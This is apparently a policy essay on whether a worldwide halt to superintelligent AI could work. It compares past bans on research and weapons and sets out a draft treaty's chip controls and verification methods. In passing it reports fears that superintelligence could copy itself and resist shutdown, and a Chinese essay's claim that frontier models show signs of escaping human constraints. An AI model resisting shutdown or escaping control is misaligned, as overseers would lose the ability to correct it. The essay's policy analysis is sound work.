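Des Browne, a former British defense secretary, thinks that all governments could agree on a ban because none would gain from a system that nobody can control. He makes the argument in *The Case for Banning Superintelligent AI, Before It's Too Late*, a guest commentary for RUSI, a British defense institute. He writes that a nuclear weapon is an instrument, whereas a superintelligence could improve itself, copy itself and resist being shut down. Before the first atomic test, physicists worried that the explosion might ignite the atmosphere, but they calculated that this was extremely unlikely. Leading AI scientists offer no such reassurance about superintelligence. Browne wants Britain to prohibit its development at home and then build a coalition for a global ban.

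If escape were certain, he would be right even about a purely selfish state. In the earlier table, A would then lose 9 points whenever anyone raced, and would gain nothing by racing too. If escape were less than certain, a country that expected its rival to race would still be tempted to race. His argument therefore depends on persuading governments that superintelligence would be uncontrollable, or on assuring each of them that the others will hold back.

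A Mindplex article argues the opposite, that if governments outlaw superintelligence, only outlaws will have it. A Western ban would leave China free to build it first. North Korea or Iran might try in secret, and criminals might use leaked code or underground laboratories. The article's proposed defense is a "good" superintelligence that can detect and stop bad ones. It also notes that tens of thousands of people signed a 2023 letter asking for a six-month pause, but the leading companies carried on.

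The warning about China is a serious objection to a ban in the West alone, but Browne wants the ban to become global. Criminals are a smaller problem for now. They can misuse released models, but they would struggle to get and hide enough chips to train a superintelligence unless the compute required falls a lot. The defense also assumes that somebody can build a superintelligence that stays good, which Browne doubts.

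### Where governments stood in December 2026

#### The United States

President Trump opposes slowing AI development. In September 2026, at the end of a summit with China's president, Xi Jinping, Trump said the United States was "not going to be putting on brakes" and compared warnings about AI to the "hoaxes" of global warming and Russian collusion. He also said he would rather not cooperate with China because the United States was leading "by a lot", according to *Trump rejects combining US-China AI efforts* (2026).

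The same summit did produce a small step toward cooperation. CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026) reports that the two leaders also agreed to use the term "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence". *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026) reports that the White House said the resulting "Super Intelligence Dialogue" would meet by November.

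Within a week, however, Trump had again rejected calls to work with China on AI safety and instead announced a voluntary accord with the leaders of six large American technology companies, as The Star's *Trump rejects calls to work with China on AI safety* (2026) reports. In November, at an Asia-Pacific summit in Shenzhen, he acknowledged that superintelligence had some bad elements that needed careful handling. But he said the United States opposed any global regulation of it and would not let anything hold it back, according to Interfax-Ukraine's *Трамп на саміті АТЕС виступив проти глобального регулювання ШІ*.

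These statements fit deadlock better than an assurance game. Trump objects that slowing down would give up an American lead, and he says little about whether China would keep its word. Better verification would not answer that objection. A later president might see the risks differently, but Roussel and colleagues note that American elections can push leaders toward short-term choices that conflict with the country's long-term interests.

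#### China

Chinese officials and party publications have taken the danger more seriously in public. In November 2026, an essay in *Qiushi*, the Communist Party's theory journal, warned that frontier models already show signs of escaping human constraints and that an intelligence explosion could threaten human survival. Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment, a research institute, called it the strongest language on existential risk to appear in such an authoritative outlet. Xi has also mentioned in a speech the risk of losing control of AI.

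Neither the essay nor the speech commits China to a halt, and Chinese companies are still investing heavily. Roussel and colleagues mention that Eddie Wu, the head of Alibaba, has announced a plan to develop superintelligence, backed by more than $53 billion. But if party leaders believe what *Qiushi* published, China's situation may be closer to an assurance game than that of the United States.

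#### The United Kingdom

Britain is trying to organize an international agreement, though not a halt. On November 30, Prime Minister Andy Burnham proposed a "Manchester Compact", which he hopes the G20, a group of the world's largest economies, will sign in November 2027. 10 Downing Street's *We need to draw a line in the sand* lists its four aims:

- People can tell when AI is going wrong and step in.
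- Developers are open about the risks and quick to report incidents.
- Independent experts can check how developers manage those risks.
- AI serves the public good and stays out of the hands of bad actors.

Companies could meet all four and keep building more capable models, unless the first turned out to be impossible for superintelligence. Burnham based his warning on a letter from Britain's AI Security Institute, which believes, with great uncertainty, that AI could advance faster than people's ability to control it. The institute also told him there is "no reliable evidence" that current safety techniques will be adequate for much more capable systems, according to The Straits Times' *Britain's Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action*.

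Burnham's plan needs American support, which Trump seems unlikely to give. The Associated Press's *UK's Burnham warns the world is at an AI tipping point* (2026) quotes a post in which Trump wrote that the only guardrail AI needs is a strong and smart president. Britain's institute also has about eight times the budget of its American counterpart, although most of the leading companies are in the United States.

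People familiar with the British government's discussions describe the compact as something like a "coalition of the willing" and a potential victory for middle powers, according to enikos.gr's *«Συμμαχία των Προθύμων» για το AI*, a summary of a Politico article. The article says that Burnham will need both American and Chinese approval, and that he will probably begin with private talks and avoid any major move when he takes over the G20 presidency from Trump in Miami in December.

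The American delegation stayed away from the 2025 G20 summit in Johannesburg, and the other leaders adopted a declaration that included principles for AI, according to the Atlantic Council's *The G20 is moving forward on global AI governance*. The other leaders could again act without the United States in Manchester, and their compact might still spread useful standards, but it would not stop the companies closest to building superintelligence.

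## What past bans and moratoria on research achieved

None of the governments with leading AI companies has agreed to a halt, but governments and scientists have halted other kinds of work. Their experience helps test the feasibility claim, which is that nobody can achieve a total, immediate, worldwide halt. Seven cases are especially relevant. They probably make bans look somewhat better than they are, because a ban looks successful if nobody discovers the violations.

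### The recombinant DNA pause

In the early 1970s, Herbert Boyer and Stanley Cohen found a way to join pieces of DNA from different organisms in a test tube. The Scientist's *Another Asilomar?* describes one fear that followed, that common laboratory bacteria carrying foreign genes might spread cancer. In July 1974, a committee of the US National Academy of Sciences led by the biochemist Paul Berg asked researchers everywhere to put off certain experiments, including giving bacteria new toxin genes and adding DNA from animal viruses. The committee had no power to enforce its request and nobody inspected laboratories, but scientists widely complied.

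The pause lasted about seven months. In February 1975, researchers met at Asilomar, a conference center in California, and agreed to resume most of the work. *Summary Statement of the Asilomar Conference on Recombinant DNA Molecules* (Berg, Baltimore and colleagues, 1975) set out four levels of containment, matched to each experiment's estimated risk. At the lowest level, staff wore laboratory coats and did not eat or smoke at work. At the highest, they entered through air locks, showered before leaving, and used bacteria that tests had shown were unlikely to spread outside the laboratory. A few experiments stayed off-limits, such as cloning DNA from the most dangerous germs. The National Institutes of Health made similar rules a condition of its grants in 1976 and relaxed them over the next several years, as researchers gained experience without the accidents they had feared.

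The pause held partly because the people who asked for it were among those best able to do the experiments. It was also short and covered only some of the field, and no company yet sold anything made with the technique. By contrast, most signatories of the 2023 letter on AI did not run the companies that would have had to stop, and those companies had competitors and investors.

### Biological weapons

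Joy based his case for relinquishment on the American decision in 1969 to give up biological weapons. The treaty that followed was less encouraging. Its members promise never to develop, produce, stockpile, acquire or retain such weapons, according to *Biological Weapons Convention*, a summary by the United Nations disarmament office (UNODA). The convention took effect in March 1975. The Geneva Protocol of 1925 had prohibited only the use of these weapons.

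According to Leitenberg's *The Biological Weapons Program of the Soviet Union* (2014), Britain's draft of the Biological Weapons Convention would also have banned research and set up on-site inspections, but American and Soviet negotiators took out both provisions. At the end of 1971, a few months before the signing, Soviet leaders approved a huge expansion of their own program. It grew to 40 or 50 research, development and production sites, some of them in a supposedly civilian organization called Biopreparat. At least seven or eight plants could together have started making thousands of tons of biological agents within a year of an order.

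Other governments had suspicions but no inspectors to check them. In 1979 anthrax escaped from a military site in Sverdlovsk and killed more than 60 people. Soviet officials blamed tainted meat, and Western experts argued about the cause for years. Firm evidence came only in October 1989, when the director of a major Soviet weapons institute defected to Britain.

Even Soviet and Russian leaders had trouble ending the program. Leitenberg describes American and British officials pressing the Soviet government to close it as many as fifteen times between May 1990 and July 1991. Mikhail Gorbachev knew about the program and denied it, while his military officials regularly lied to him. Boris Yeltsin admitted its existence in 1992 and promised to abolish it, but left the same officials in their jobs. Russia agreed that year to open its military laboratories to foreign visitors, then drew out the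 negotiations until they ended in 1996. Three of the laboratories were still closed to outsiders in 2014. A leader's signature on an AI treaty might likewise do little to stop a secret program if the people running it wanted to continue.

The United States used a double agent to tell the Soviets that it was continuing a secret weapons program it had actually stopped. Leitenberg interviewed former Soviet officials and concluded that this disinformation did not cause the Soviet violation. But without inspections, the United States would have struggled to prove that it was complying.

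The convention may still have done some good. Most countries stayed out of the field, and despite many years of research, Soviet stockpiles in 1990 still contained no genetically modified germs. But checking compliance remains a problem. Tiroler Tageszeitung's *Einigung auf Expertengruppe zur Stärkung der Biowaffenkonvention* reports that after about twenty years of deadlock, the 184 member countries agreed in December 2022 to have experts study possible methods.

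### Nuclear weapons

The Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT), in force since 1970, let the United States, the Soviet Union, Britain, France and China keep their weapons and continue to design new ones, so it was never a worldwide halt. These five countries did promise to pursue disarmament. Other members promised not to acquire nuclear weapons, and in return could get help with peaceful nuclear energy.

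Inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency mainly track nuclear material. A bomb needs plutonium or highly enriched uranium, which are difficult to make and usually require large facilities. The knowledge is easier to get, as three young physicists at Livermore showed by designing a credible weapon from public sources. Controlling the material has therefore mattered more than controlling the physics. For AI, the nearest equivalent to that material is AI chips.

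Inspectors under the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty missed a secret nuclear weapons program that Iraq ran in the 1980s while they were visiting its declared sites. They learned its full extent only after the 1991 Gulf War. In 2003 North Korea announced that it was leaving the treaty, and it tested a bomb three years later. India and Pakistan never joined and have both tested nuclear weapons. Israel also stayed out, and most experts believe it had a bomb before the treaty took effect.

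In 1963 President Kennedy feared that 15 to 25 countries might have nuclear weapons by the 1970s. Nine have them now, and they held 12,241 warheads in January 2025, according to Geo News' *UN nuclear nonproliferation talks fail after four weeks of negotiations* (2026). The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty is only part of the reason so few countries have them. Japan and Germany could have built their own bombs but rely on American protection, which gives them much of the same security.

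Agreement among the members of the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) has weakened. In May 2026, the treaty's review conference failed for the third time in a row. *The 11th NPT Review Conference ends with a whimper* (Goodman, 2026) attributes the latest deadlock to a dispute over Iran. The treaty remains in force, but these failures show how hard it is to keep almost every country in agreement for half a century.

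### Ozone-destroying gases

In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland warned that chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), used in refrigerators, spray cans and foam, could destroy the ozone layer. Governments agreed to cut production in the Montreal Protocol of 1987, which every country has now joined. They later strengthened it to end almost all production by 1996 in rich countries and by 2010 in poorer ones.

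Phasing out CFCs was easier because chemical companies could develop substitutes, a fund helped poorer countries pay for the change, and members restricted trade in CFCs with countries that stayed out. A government that refused to join would have lost suppliers and customers without gaining any important advantage.

Even so, someone broke the ban on CFCs. In 2018 Stephen Montzka of the US National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration and colleagues reported that annual global emissions of CFC-11 had risen by about 13,000 metric tons, or roughly a quarter, after 2012, although declared production was close to zero. Another team used measurements from South Korea and Japan to trace 40–60% of the increase to eastern China, where a campaign group had found factories using the gas to make foam. The Chinese government tightened enforcement, and by 2019 emissions had fallen back to about their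 earlier level.

Scientists detected the violation because CFC-11 spreads through the whole atmosphere and stays there for decades, so a few stations can measure the world's emissions. Even so, they published the evidence about six years after emissions began to rise. AI research leaves no comparable trace in the atmosphere, and a six-year delay would be far too long if the violation were a secret attempt to build superintelligence.

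### Two limits on work with human embryos

The 14-day limit bars researchers from growing a human embryo in the laboratory for more than two weeks after fertilization. Around then a line of cells called the primitive streak appears, and the embryo can usually no longer split into twins. An American ethics board proposed the limit in 1979, and a British committee led by the philosopher Mary Warnock recommended it in 1984. Britain made it law in 1990, and its regulator licenses and inspects the laboratories. At least a dozen countries have adopted the limit in laws or guidelines.

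Scientists have not openly broken the 14-day limit on growing human embryos in the laboratory, but for most of its history they could not have, because the embryos died after about nine days. In 2016 two teams kept embryos alive for 12 or 13 days and then stopped because of the limit. Once the limit began to restrict experiments, more scientists wanted to change it. The International Society for Stem Cell Research dropped its absolute ban on going past 14 days in 2021, and Britain's regulator proposed extending the limit to 28 days in 2024.

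Biologists have also learned to make embryo-like structures from stem cells, without fertilizing an egg. Rules written for fertilized eggs may not cover these structures. *Danger in the mirror* (Ireland, 2026) quotes Sana Zakaria of RAND Europe as saying that synthetic embryos caught people "completely off guard". A definition of AI research could become outdated in the same way if a different kind of system replaced today's neural networks.

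The norm against heritable gene editing was tested over a shorter period. Heritable editing changes the DNA of an egg, sperm or embryo in a way that a child's descendants can inherit. In 2015 an international summit of scientists called it irresponsible to try this in a pregnancy before researchers had resolved the safety problems and society broadly agreed to it. Many countries, including China, forbade it by law or guidelines.

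In November 2018 He Jiankui, a biophysicist in Shenzhen, announced the birth of twin girls whose embryos he had edited to try to protect them from HIV. A third edited child was born later. His team had forged an ethics approval, and several American scientists who had heard about his plans did not report them. The public found out when a journalist noticed the trial in a Chinese register and He Jiankui posted videos about the twins. A Chinese court sentenced him to three years in prison.

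Most scientists condemned He Jiankui for creating babies from gene-edited embryos, and China made the practice a crime in 2021. The breach may have strengthened the norm against it. But one small team was able to break that norm, and the authorities learned of it only after twin girls were born. In 2025 an American startup called Preventive raised about $30 million to study whether embryo editing could be made safe, so some investors expect the ban to end.

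### Mirror bacteria

The newest case, which concerns mirror bacteria, most closely resembles a halt on superintelligence because a single success might cause irreversible harm everywhere. Many biological molecules could exist in two mirror-image forms, like left and right hands, but living things use mostly one form of each. A mirror bacterium would consist entirely of the opposite forms. It might evade the immune defenses of people, animals and plants, as well as most of the viruses and microbes that kill ordinary bacteria.

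In December 2024, 38 scientists called on the world not to create mirror bacteria unless strong evidence emerges that doing so would be safe (Adamala, Agashe and colleagues, *Confronting risks of mirror life*). Some of them had hoped to build mirror bacteria themselves. They opposed even a version that needs artificial nutrients to survive, because evolution or human error could defeat that safeguard and other people could fairly easily remove it.

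Proponents of a ban on mirror bacteria want governments to forbid research aimed at creating them, and funders to refuse to pay for it. They would also stop anyone from making a complete mirror genome or a full set of mirror proteins. They would still allow research on individual mirror molecules, which might make longer-lasting drugs, and they think most work on synthetic cells should continue. The ban is much narrower than a halt on synthetic biology.

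Efforts to prevent the creation of mirror life are so far mostly voluntary. Several American funders have said they will not support attempts to create it, and UNESCO's bioethics committee has recommended a worldwide moratorium. As recently as 2019, however, the US National Science Foundation gave $4 million to a group that wanted to build mirror cells. In February, Ireland reported that major scientific bodies had still not declared a moratorium, which disappointed Paul-Enguerrand Fady, a biosecurity expert who considered a ban on deliberate attempts "a simple ask".

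Agreeing on which earlier steps to forbid is much harder. A mirror ribosome, a machine that would assemble mirror proteins, could simplify drug manufacturing but also bring mirror life much closer. WHO's *Questions and answers on mirror biology and mirror life* (2026) notes that some scientists consider building one a red line. The Straits Times' *Mirror life and why we should avoid creating it* calls for a control on supplies, with companies screening orders for synthetic DNA and RNA.

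Nobody can build a mirror bacterium yet, so refraining from it requires little sacrifice and has not faced a real test. *A Policymaker's Guide to Mirror Life* (Glickstein, 2026) puts the capability 10 to 30 years away. UN science advisers warned in March that laboratories had already built several of the basic parts (Ireland, 2026, *Mirror life is a very, very bad idea*). *A U.S. Strategy to Prevent the Creation of Mirror Life*, from Homeland Security News Wire, reports that RAND favors acting before anyone succeeds because there are few reliable warning signs and, by the time an experiment succeeds, it might be too late for containment.

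### How AI and brain research compare

The entries below are rough judgments. "Capable actors" means those able to do the forbidden thing when the ban or norm began, except in the last two rows, which describe the situation now.

| Case | Commercial value | Military value | Ease of detection | Capable actors | Clarity of the forbidden act |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recombinant DNA pause | Low at first, very high later | Uncertain | Low | Few laboratories | Fairly clear |
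| Biological weapons | Low | Moderate | Low | Many governments | Often depends on purpose |
| Nuclear weapons | Low for bombs, high for reactors | Very high | Fairly high | Several governments, with more likely to follow | Clear |
| CFC production | High, with substitutes | Low | High, after a delay | Many companies | Very clear |
| Embryos past 14 days | Low | None | Low without inspections | None | Very clear |
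| Heritable gene editing | Possibly high | Low | Low before a birth | Many laboratories | Clear |
| Mirror bacteria | Low | Low unless someone could control them | Low | None | Clear for the organism, disputed for earlier steps |
| AI research | Very high | Very high | Fairly high for huge training runs, low for small experiments | Few companies at the frontier, many researchers elsewhere | Unclear |
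| Cortical research | Moderate, mainly medical | Low at present | Low | Many universities and hospitals | Unclear |

AI research is unusual in having both very high commercial value and very high military value. Nuclear weapons come closest, and governments managed only to limit how many countries have them. Military powers are already resisting rules on AI that are much milder than a halt. In November, countries at a UN conference agreed to work on a possible accord on autonomous weapons by 2028 but did not commit to binding rules. WFTV's *Nations agree to extend talks on AI killer robots* reports that activists accused Russia and the United States of blocking stronger language.

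A ban on AI research would be easier to enforce than a ban on biology research in one way. Training a leading model still takes a large stock of specialized chips, so a secret project would currently look more like a nuclear program than like He's small team. Better algorithms would gradually remove this advantage. AI would then be valuable enough for an arms race and easy enough for a small group to develop in secret, a combination that none of the seven cases had.

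Cortical research has less value to rival governments, but a ban on all of it would be vague and hard to check. The two embryo rules suggest a narrower approach, since each forbids one recognizable act and allows most of the surrounding research. A law against running an emulation of a complete human brain would be similar, and it would be much easier to write than a law against studying how the cortex works.

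### Grace's case that societies can say no

In *Let's think about slowing down AI* (2022), Katja Grace, who leads the research group AI Impacts, disputes the idea that people must build every technology they can. She starts with machines that nobody wants because they would do their owners no good, and no treaty is needed to prevent those. Superintelligence belongs in this category if it would probably destroy its makers, although people might still build it by mistake.

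She also lists technologies that people do want but that she thinks would be much further along without concerns about safety or ethics, including nuclear power, fracking, genetically modified food, geoengineering and human cloning. She gives the example of vaccines against group A streptococcus, which the US Food and Drug Administration banned from human trials from the 1970s to the 2000s, while the disease killed about 500,000 people a year worldwide. She is especially interested in human genetic modification because it might make a country more competitive, yet countries have barely pursued it, even without an explicit agreement to hold back.

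Grace also argues that economic pressure is weaker than people assume. Alexander Fleming noticed in 1928 that a mold killed bacteria, but nobody made a serious effort to turn the discovery into a drug until 1939. Bacterial illnesses killed about 300,000 Americans in 1930 alone. She thinks people could slow AI on purpose, since they neglected penicillin for eleven years without trying to stop it.

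*Can a technology really be stopped?*, a page on the website for *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, similarly points to existing rules in the United States. States require licenses for hairdressers, and the country regulates housing, drugs and nuclear power so strictly that, in the page's view, many of the rules are harmful. The page argues that it would be absurd to hold back medicine and energy but not something that could kill everyone. It attributes the lack of a ban mainly to people's failure to understand the threat.

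#### Advantage and substitutes

One objection is that the technologies people gave up offered less advantage than AI or had good substitutes. Refrigerators can work without CFCs, and power companies can use gas instead of uranium. WHO thinks chemical methods could supply enough mirror molecules for medicine without mirror bacteria. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) contrasts mirror bacteria, which seem to have few benefits, with nuclear weapons, which gave their owners a strategic advantage.

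The objection does not explain all of Grace's examples. A streptococcus vaccine would have been very valuable, and antibiotics were only a partial substitute. But a country that delays a vaccine does not usually fear that its rivals will use theirs to defeat it. AI is hard to stop more because of the advantage it gives over rivals than because of its total value. By that measure, Grace's best example is human genetic enhancement, but its benefits would be uncertain and take decades, whereas AI already makes money and has military uses.

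Grace's argument about worthless machines is a partial answer to this, since leaders who expected to lose control of a superintelligence would have less reason to race for it. But the weaker models developed on the way are useful, and companies make them with much the same methods, so a government could reject superintelligence and still want every model that comes before it. Scientists think they can forbid mirror organisms and keep most of the benefits of mirror-life research. A ban on superintelligence would need a similar dividing line. It might allow medical AI with oversight, as *If Anyone Builds It* suggests, but nobody has found a line as clear as the one between a mirror molecule and a living mirror cell.

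Grace therefore refutes the claim that people cannot refuse a valuable technology. But neither her examples nor the seven cases include rival powers all refusing a technology that each expected to be decisive.

### Slowing and stopping

Several of these measures achieved a lot without stopping the activity completely. Far fewer countries have nuclear weapons than Kennedy feared, and CFC production is a tiny fraction of what it was. Grace thinks people often dismiss this kind of success because they believe that a halt achieves nothing unless it lasts forever, and that a rule is worthless unless it stops every dangerous project.

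Premise 5, under which one project anywhere would be enough, sets a much stricter standard. If a single nuclear test by a new country had been enough to cause a catastrophe, the NPT would have failed in 1974, when India tested its first device. By the same standard, the Biological Weapons Convention would have failed on the day it took effect, the ban on CFCs within a few years of the 2010 deadline, and the norm against edited babies in 2018. The recombinant DNA pause seems to have held, but it lasted only seven months. The remaining two cases provide little evidence, because until recently nobody could grow an embryo to 14 days, and nobody can yet build a mirror bacterium.

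This comparison is a little unfair because the treaties' negotiators knew the world could survive some violations and designed the enforcement accordingly. Governments that believed one violation could end civilization would presumably spend far more on inspections. The cases are still strong evidence against expecting any worldwide ban to hold perfectly for decades. They are much weaker evidence against a temporary halt, which could be worth having even if someone eventually cheated.

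Past agreements also cast doubt on the word "immediate" in the feasibility claim. Berg's committee got its pause within about a year of the discovery that prompted it, by asking a small group of scientists to postpone a few experiments. Binding worldwide agreements have taken much longer. The Montreal Protocol came 13 years after Molina and Rowland's warning, and poorer countries didn't have to end CFC production for another 23. The NPT took effect 25 years after the first atomic bomb. Scientists first warned about mirror life in 1992, and there is still no binding worldwide ban. A frightening event might speed up negotiations, but an immediate halt to AI research would probably have to begin as a voluntary pause among a few companies or governments, with a treaty to follow.

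### Bans on use and bans on knowledge

The seven cases also forbid less than a total halt would. The Montreal Protocol restricts the production and trade of certain chemicals, but chemists may still study them. The NPT limits who can have nuclear weapons and does not restrict the study of nuclear physics. The embryo rules forbid particular acts, while scientists continue to study human development and edit genes in other ways. Even Berg's pause covered only some experiments, and the participants at Asilomar wanted more research into the risks.

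Negotiators came closest to a permanent ban on research with Britain's draft of the Biological Weapons Convention, but they removed the research ban. It could have covered vaccine work, which, as Hughes noted, no country gave up. Vaccine work uses the same germs as weapons work, which helps explain how Soviet scientists could hide a weapons program inside an apparently medical organization.

People have suppressed knowledge for shorter periods. Grace mentions that around 1940 the physicist Leo Szilard and others arranged for scientists to withhold nuclear findings that might help Germany. Journals could record who made a discovery first and publish it later, which reduced the harm to the scientists' careers. But in 1942 the Soviet physicist Georgy Flyorov noticed that American papers on nuclear fission had disappeared from the journals, guessed that the Americans were working on a bomb, and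 wrote to Stalin to urge a Soviet program.

A total halt would ban two entire fields, most of whose researchers are trying to do something useful, and no government has ever sustained a worldwide ban like that. This strongly supports the claim that a total halt is infeasible, though history can't prove that one is impossible. A narrower ban on training more capable general-purpose models has better precedents, because it could control specialized equipment, as the NPT does with nuclear material, and forbid a defined act, as the embryo rules do. It would also have to restrict research on training methods, since better methods would weaken a limit on compute, and the precedents for that restriction are the weakest.

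## What a global halt would require in practice

A narrow ban on training more capable AI has better precedents than a total halt, but governments would still have to create most of the systems needed to carry it out. The draft treaty by Scher and colleagues is a useful worked example because it sets deadlines, numerical limits and procedures. They call the numbers guesses that negotiators should revise.

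### Who would sign first

The United States and China would start the agreement and form its Executive Council, which would decide by consensus. Other countries could join the agreement without a vote, and the Council could later admit the more powerful ones as Council members. A technical body under a director-general would track chips, check how people use them and control research. The director-general could tighten the limits overnight in an emergency, but the change would lapse after 30 days unless the Council approved it.

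Taiwan makes most of the world's AI chips, and China claims it as its own territory. Scher and colleagues suggest copying the arrangement for inspecting Taiwan's nuclear sites. Taiwan is not a party to the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, but it lets the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) inspect those sites under a three-way agreement with the United States.

Countries that stayed out would lose access to new AI chips and the machines that make them, which would give them a reason to join. They could still rent monitored chips over the internet.

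The two founding members have taken only a small step in this direction by agreeing to set up an incident channel in September. Scher and colleagues imagine governments building up to the treaty and beyond in six stages, the second of which includes a similar channel.

### Limits on chips and training runs

The draft would require any group of connected or neighboring chips with more computing power than 16 Nvidia H100s to be in a declared and monitored building. Owners could keep their chips and use them remotely. Large data centers could stay where they are, while smaller groups of chips would move into shared facilities.

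The number 16 fits the draft's limits on training. Sixteen H100s take about a week to reach 10^22 FLOP, the point at which training requires approval, and two years to reach 10^24, the point at which it is banned. Very few individuals own that many chips, and a lower number would be harder to enforce.

A developer who wanted to train a model between those two levels would have to show inspectors all the code and data. American and Chinese inspectors at the site would both have to approve the run in writing, so a Chinese inspector could stop an American university's project, and vice versa. The developer could use only methods from an approved list. Inspectors could ask for copies of the model during training, and the technical body could order a pause if the model looked dangerous. The technical body could also make exceptions for uses such as self-driving cars and medical technology, even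 above the usual limit.

Countries would have 120 days to find and register every covered cluster. After that, they would update the register every 90 days and give two weeks' notice before moving any chips. A broken chip would count as working until inspectors certified its destruction.

Scher and colleagues estimate how soon authorities could register clusters of different sizes:

| Size of cluster, in H100s | Time needed to reach 10^24 FLOP | When authorities could register it |
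|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 3 hours | Day 1 |
| 10,000 | 28 hours | Day 1 |
| 1,000 | 12 days | Day 10 |
| 100 | 117 days | Day 100 |
| 16 | 2 years | Year 2 |

On this schedule, authorities would reach most clusters shortly before those clusters could finish a forbidden run started on the first day. The very largest could finish one within hours, but their locations are mostly public. The estimate for the smallest clusters is at least eight months past the draft's 120-day deadline.

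To find AI chips, authorities would combine sales records, compulsory reporting, tip-offs, satellite images and data on electricity use. A hundred thousand H100 chips draw 70 megawatts before any cooling, so their power supply is visible from space. Sixteen draw only about 11 kilowatts and would be hard to detect this way. Sales records would also have gaps. Scher and colleagues think smugglers had probably taken between 100,000 and 1 million H100s into China by 2025.

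*How to Catch a GPU* (2026) compares eight proposals for enforcing an AI agreement, and only the one by Scher and colleagues calls for moving chips into monitored buildings. They consider this the only feasible option at present, short of destroying the chips, because today's chips are not secure enough to monitor remotely.

### Control of chip factories

Inspectors would follow each new AI chip from the factory to the data center. An AI chip combines a processor with high-bandwidth memory, which supplies data about as fast as the processor can use it. TSMC makes about 90% of the most advanced processors, and two or three companies make nearly all the memory. Inspectors would monitor both kinds of factory and the plants that assemble and test the chips. Any plant they could not monitor would have to stop making AI chips.

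Under Scher and colleagues' proposal, members could normally sell chips to each other, since a chip is useful for only a few years. Selling chipmaking machines would need the consent of the whole Council, because a country could otherwise join, build up its own chip industry and then leave. The Council could also cap the number of chips made each year, so that no country could stockpile them.

Inspecting chips is harder than inspecting missiles. Under a 1987 treaty on nuclear missiles, American and Soviet inspectors could weigh or x-ray trucks as they left a factory. Weighing a chip doesn't show what it does, so inspectors would need access to the factories and some knowledge of the designs, which companies guard closely.

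### Inspections, disputes and the use of force

If a country had credible evidence of a secret project, it could ask for a challenge inspection. The suspected country would have to open the site within 24 hours, and officials could search people and vehicles that left in the meantime. No country would face more than 20 such inspections a year.

A serious weakness of this procedure is that the Council would have to approve each inspection by consensus, so the United States and China could each block an inspection of their own territory. Scher notes that the Chemical Weapons Convention gives members no right to refuse a challenge inspection, although no member has ever requested one. The draft partly makes up for the veto by giving both governments all the information the technical body collects and letting each do its own intelligence work, and using the veto would also look suspicious.

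Under the draft, a country that received a complaint would have 36 hours to acknowledge it and five days to explain itself, half the time the chemical weapons treaty allows. If the Council then found a violation, it could demand more monitoring, take away hardware, call for sanctions or recommend "Protective Actions". The Council could hardly find against the United States or China, since each would have a vote.

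Protective Actions include cyberattacks, seizing chips and military strikes on data centers. Any member could take them on credible evidence without waiting for the Council, which would review them afterward. Except in an emergency, the member would first have to try measures such as sanctions or an appeal to the UN Security Council. It would also have to explain publicly what it was attacking and why, and stop once the threat was gone. It could not use the action to take territory or change a government. The other members would promise not to retaliate.

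Scher and colleagues cite as precedents the computer worm Stuxnet, which destroyed many of Iran's uranium centrifuges around 2010, and the Israeli and American airstrikes on Iranian nuclear sites in June 2025. Iran had no nuclear weapons to respond with. Bombing an American or Chinese data center could start a nuclear war, and a government that had already broken the treaty might well break its promise not to retaliate. The threat of force is therefore believable mainly against weaker countries.

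A way to disable chips without an attack would be more useful between the two founders. Scher and colleagues mention kill switches and data centers in third countries, both of which the AI Futures Project has also proposed. Another option is chips that stop working unless several countries keep renewing their licenses. The draft includes none of these three methods.

*If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* also supports kill switches. Its page *Can a technology really be stopped?* calls them a relatively cheap step that would help in marginal cases but not solve the problem alone.

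A country could leave the treaty with 12 months' notice, but it would first have to surrender or destroy its clusters and advanced chipmaking machines. It could still face attack afterward if it worked toward superintelligence. It is hard to imagine the United States or China complying. If either refused, the treaty would probably end.

### What inspectors could see

*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) reviews dozens of ways for one government to check whether another is complying. It assumes that the cheating government is powerful and willing to spend billions of dollars. The last column gives the paper's November 2024 estimate of how long each method would take to develop.

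| Method | What it can show | What it can't show | Time to develop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chip registers and visits to data centers | Whether declared chips are present | Whether undeclared chips exist | Under 1 year |
| Satellite images | Large construction sites and power lines | Whether a data center is for AI | Under 1 year |
| Slow connections between groups of chips | That the groups can't easily train one model together | What each group does by itself | Under 1 year |
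| Interviews and whistleblowers | Almost anything that people know | Anything that nobody will reveal | Under 1 year |
| Signals that measure a chip's distance from known servers | Roughly where a chip is | What the chip is doing | 2–4 years |
| Repeating samples of declared work | Whether training happened as described | Work that nobody declared | 1–5 years |
| Tamper-proof monitoring hardware beside each chip | What the chip is doing | Anything about chips without the hardware | 2–5 years |

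#### Slow connections

Chips that train one model together have to keep sharing corrections to its weights. For a model with 70 billion weights stored in two bytes each, each exchange can reach 140 gigabytes. When a finished model runs, only text goes in and out, and a page of text takes a few kilobytes. Inspectors could therefore divide a data center into groups of perhaps 128 chips, with fast connections inside each group and slow ones between groups. Companies could keep serving customers but would struggle to train a very large model. Inspectors could check the arrangement by looking at the cables and installing cameras, without reading any code.

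Scher and Thiergart consider this one of the most promising methods if governments need one soon. It would make video models harder to run, and it would stop working if researchers learned to train models with much less communication. It would also be too weak to enforce the draft's limits by itself, since a single group of 128 H100s could reach 10^24 FLOP in about three months.

#### Repeating samples

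A developer could keep a complete record of each training run, including copies of the model saved at regular intervals. Inspectors would pick some intervals at random, repeat the training for those intervals and compare the results with the record. If the record were false for 5% of the intervals and inspectors checked 60 of them, they would have about a 95% chance of picking at least one false interval. Inspectors would need a computer that both governments trusted not to leak the model, and none exists yet.

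Operators could then add up all the chip time that inspectors had verified and show that too little remained for a forbidden run. A site with 10,000 H100s can reach the draft's limit of 10^24 FLOP in 28 hours, so it would have to account for 99.7% of its chip time each year. A site with 100,000 would have to account for 99.97%. Even honest records may not be that exact, because chips often repeat calculations to save memory. In an example from Scher and Thiergart, a run declared as 10^25 FLOP actually takes 1.5×10^25, a difference of five times the limit.

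#### Searching for undeclared sites

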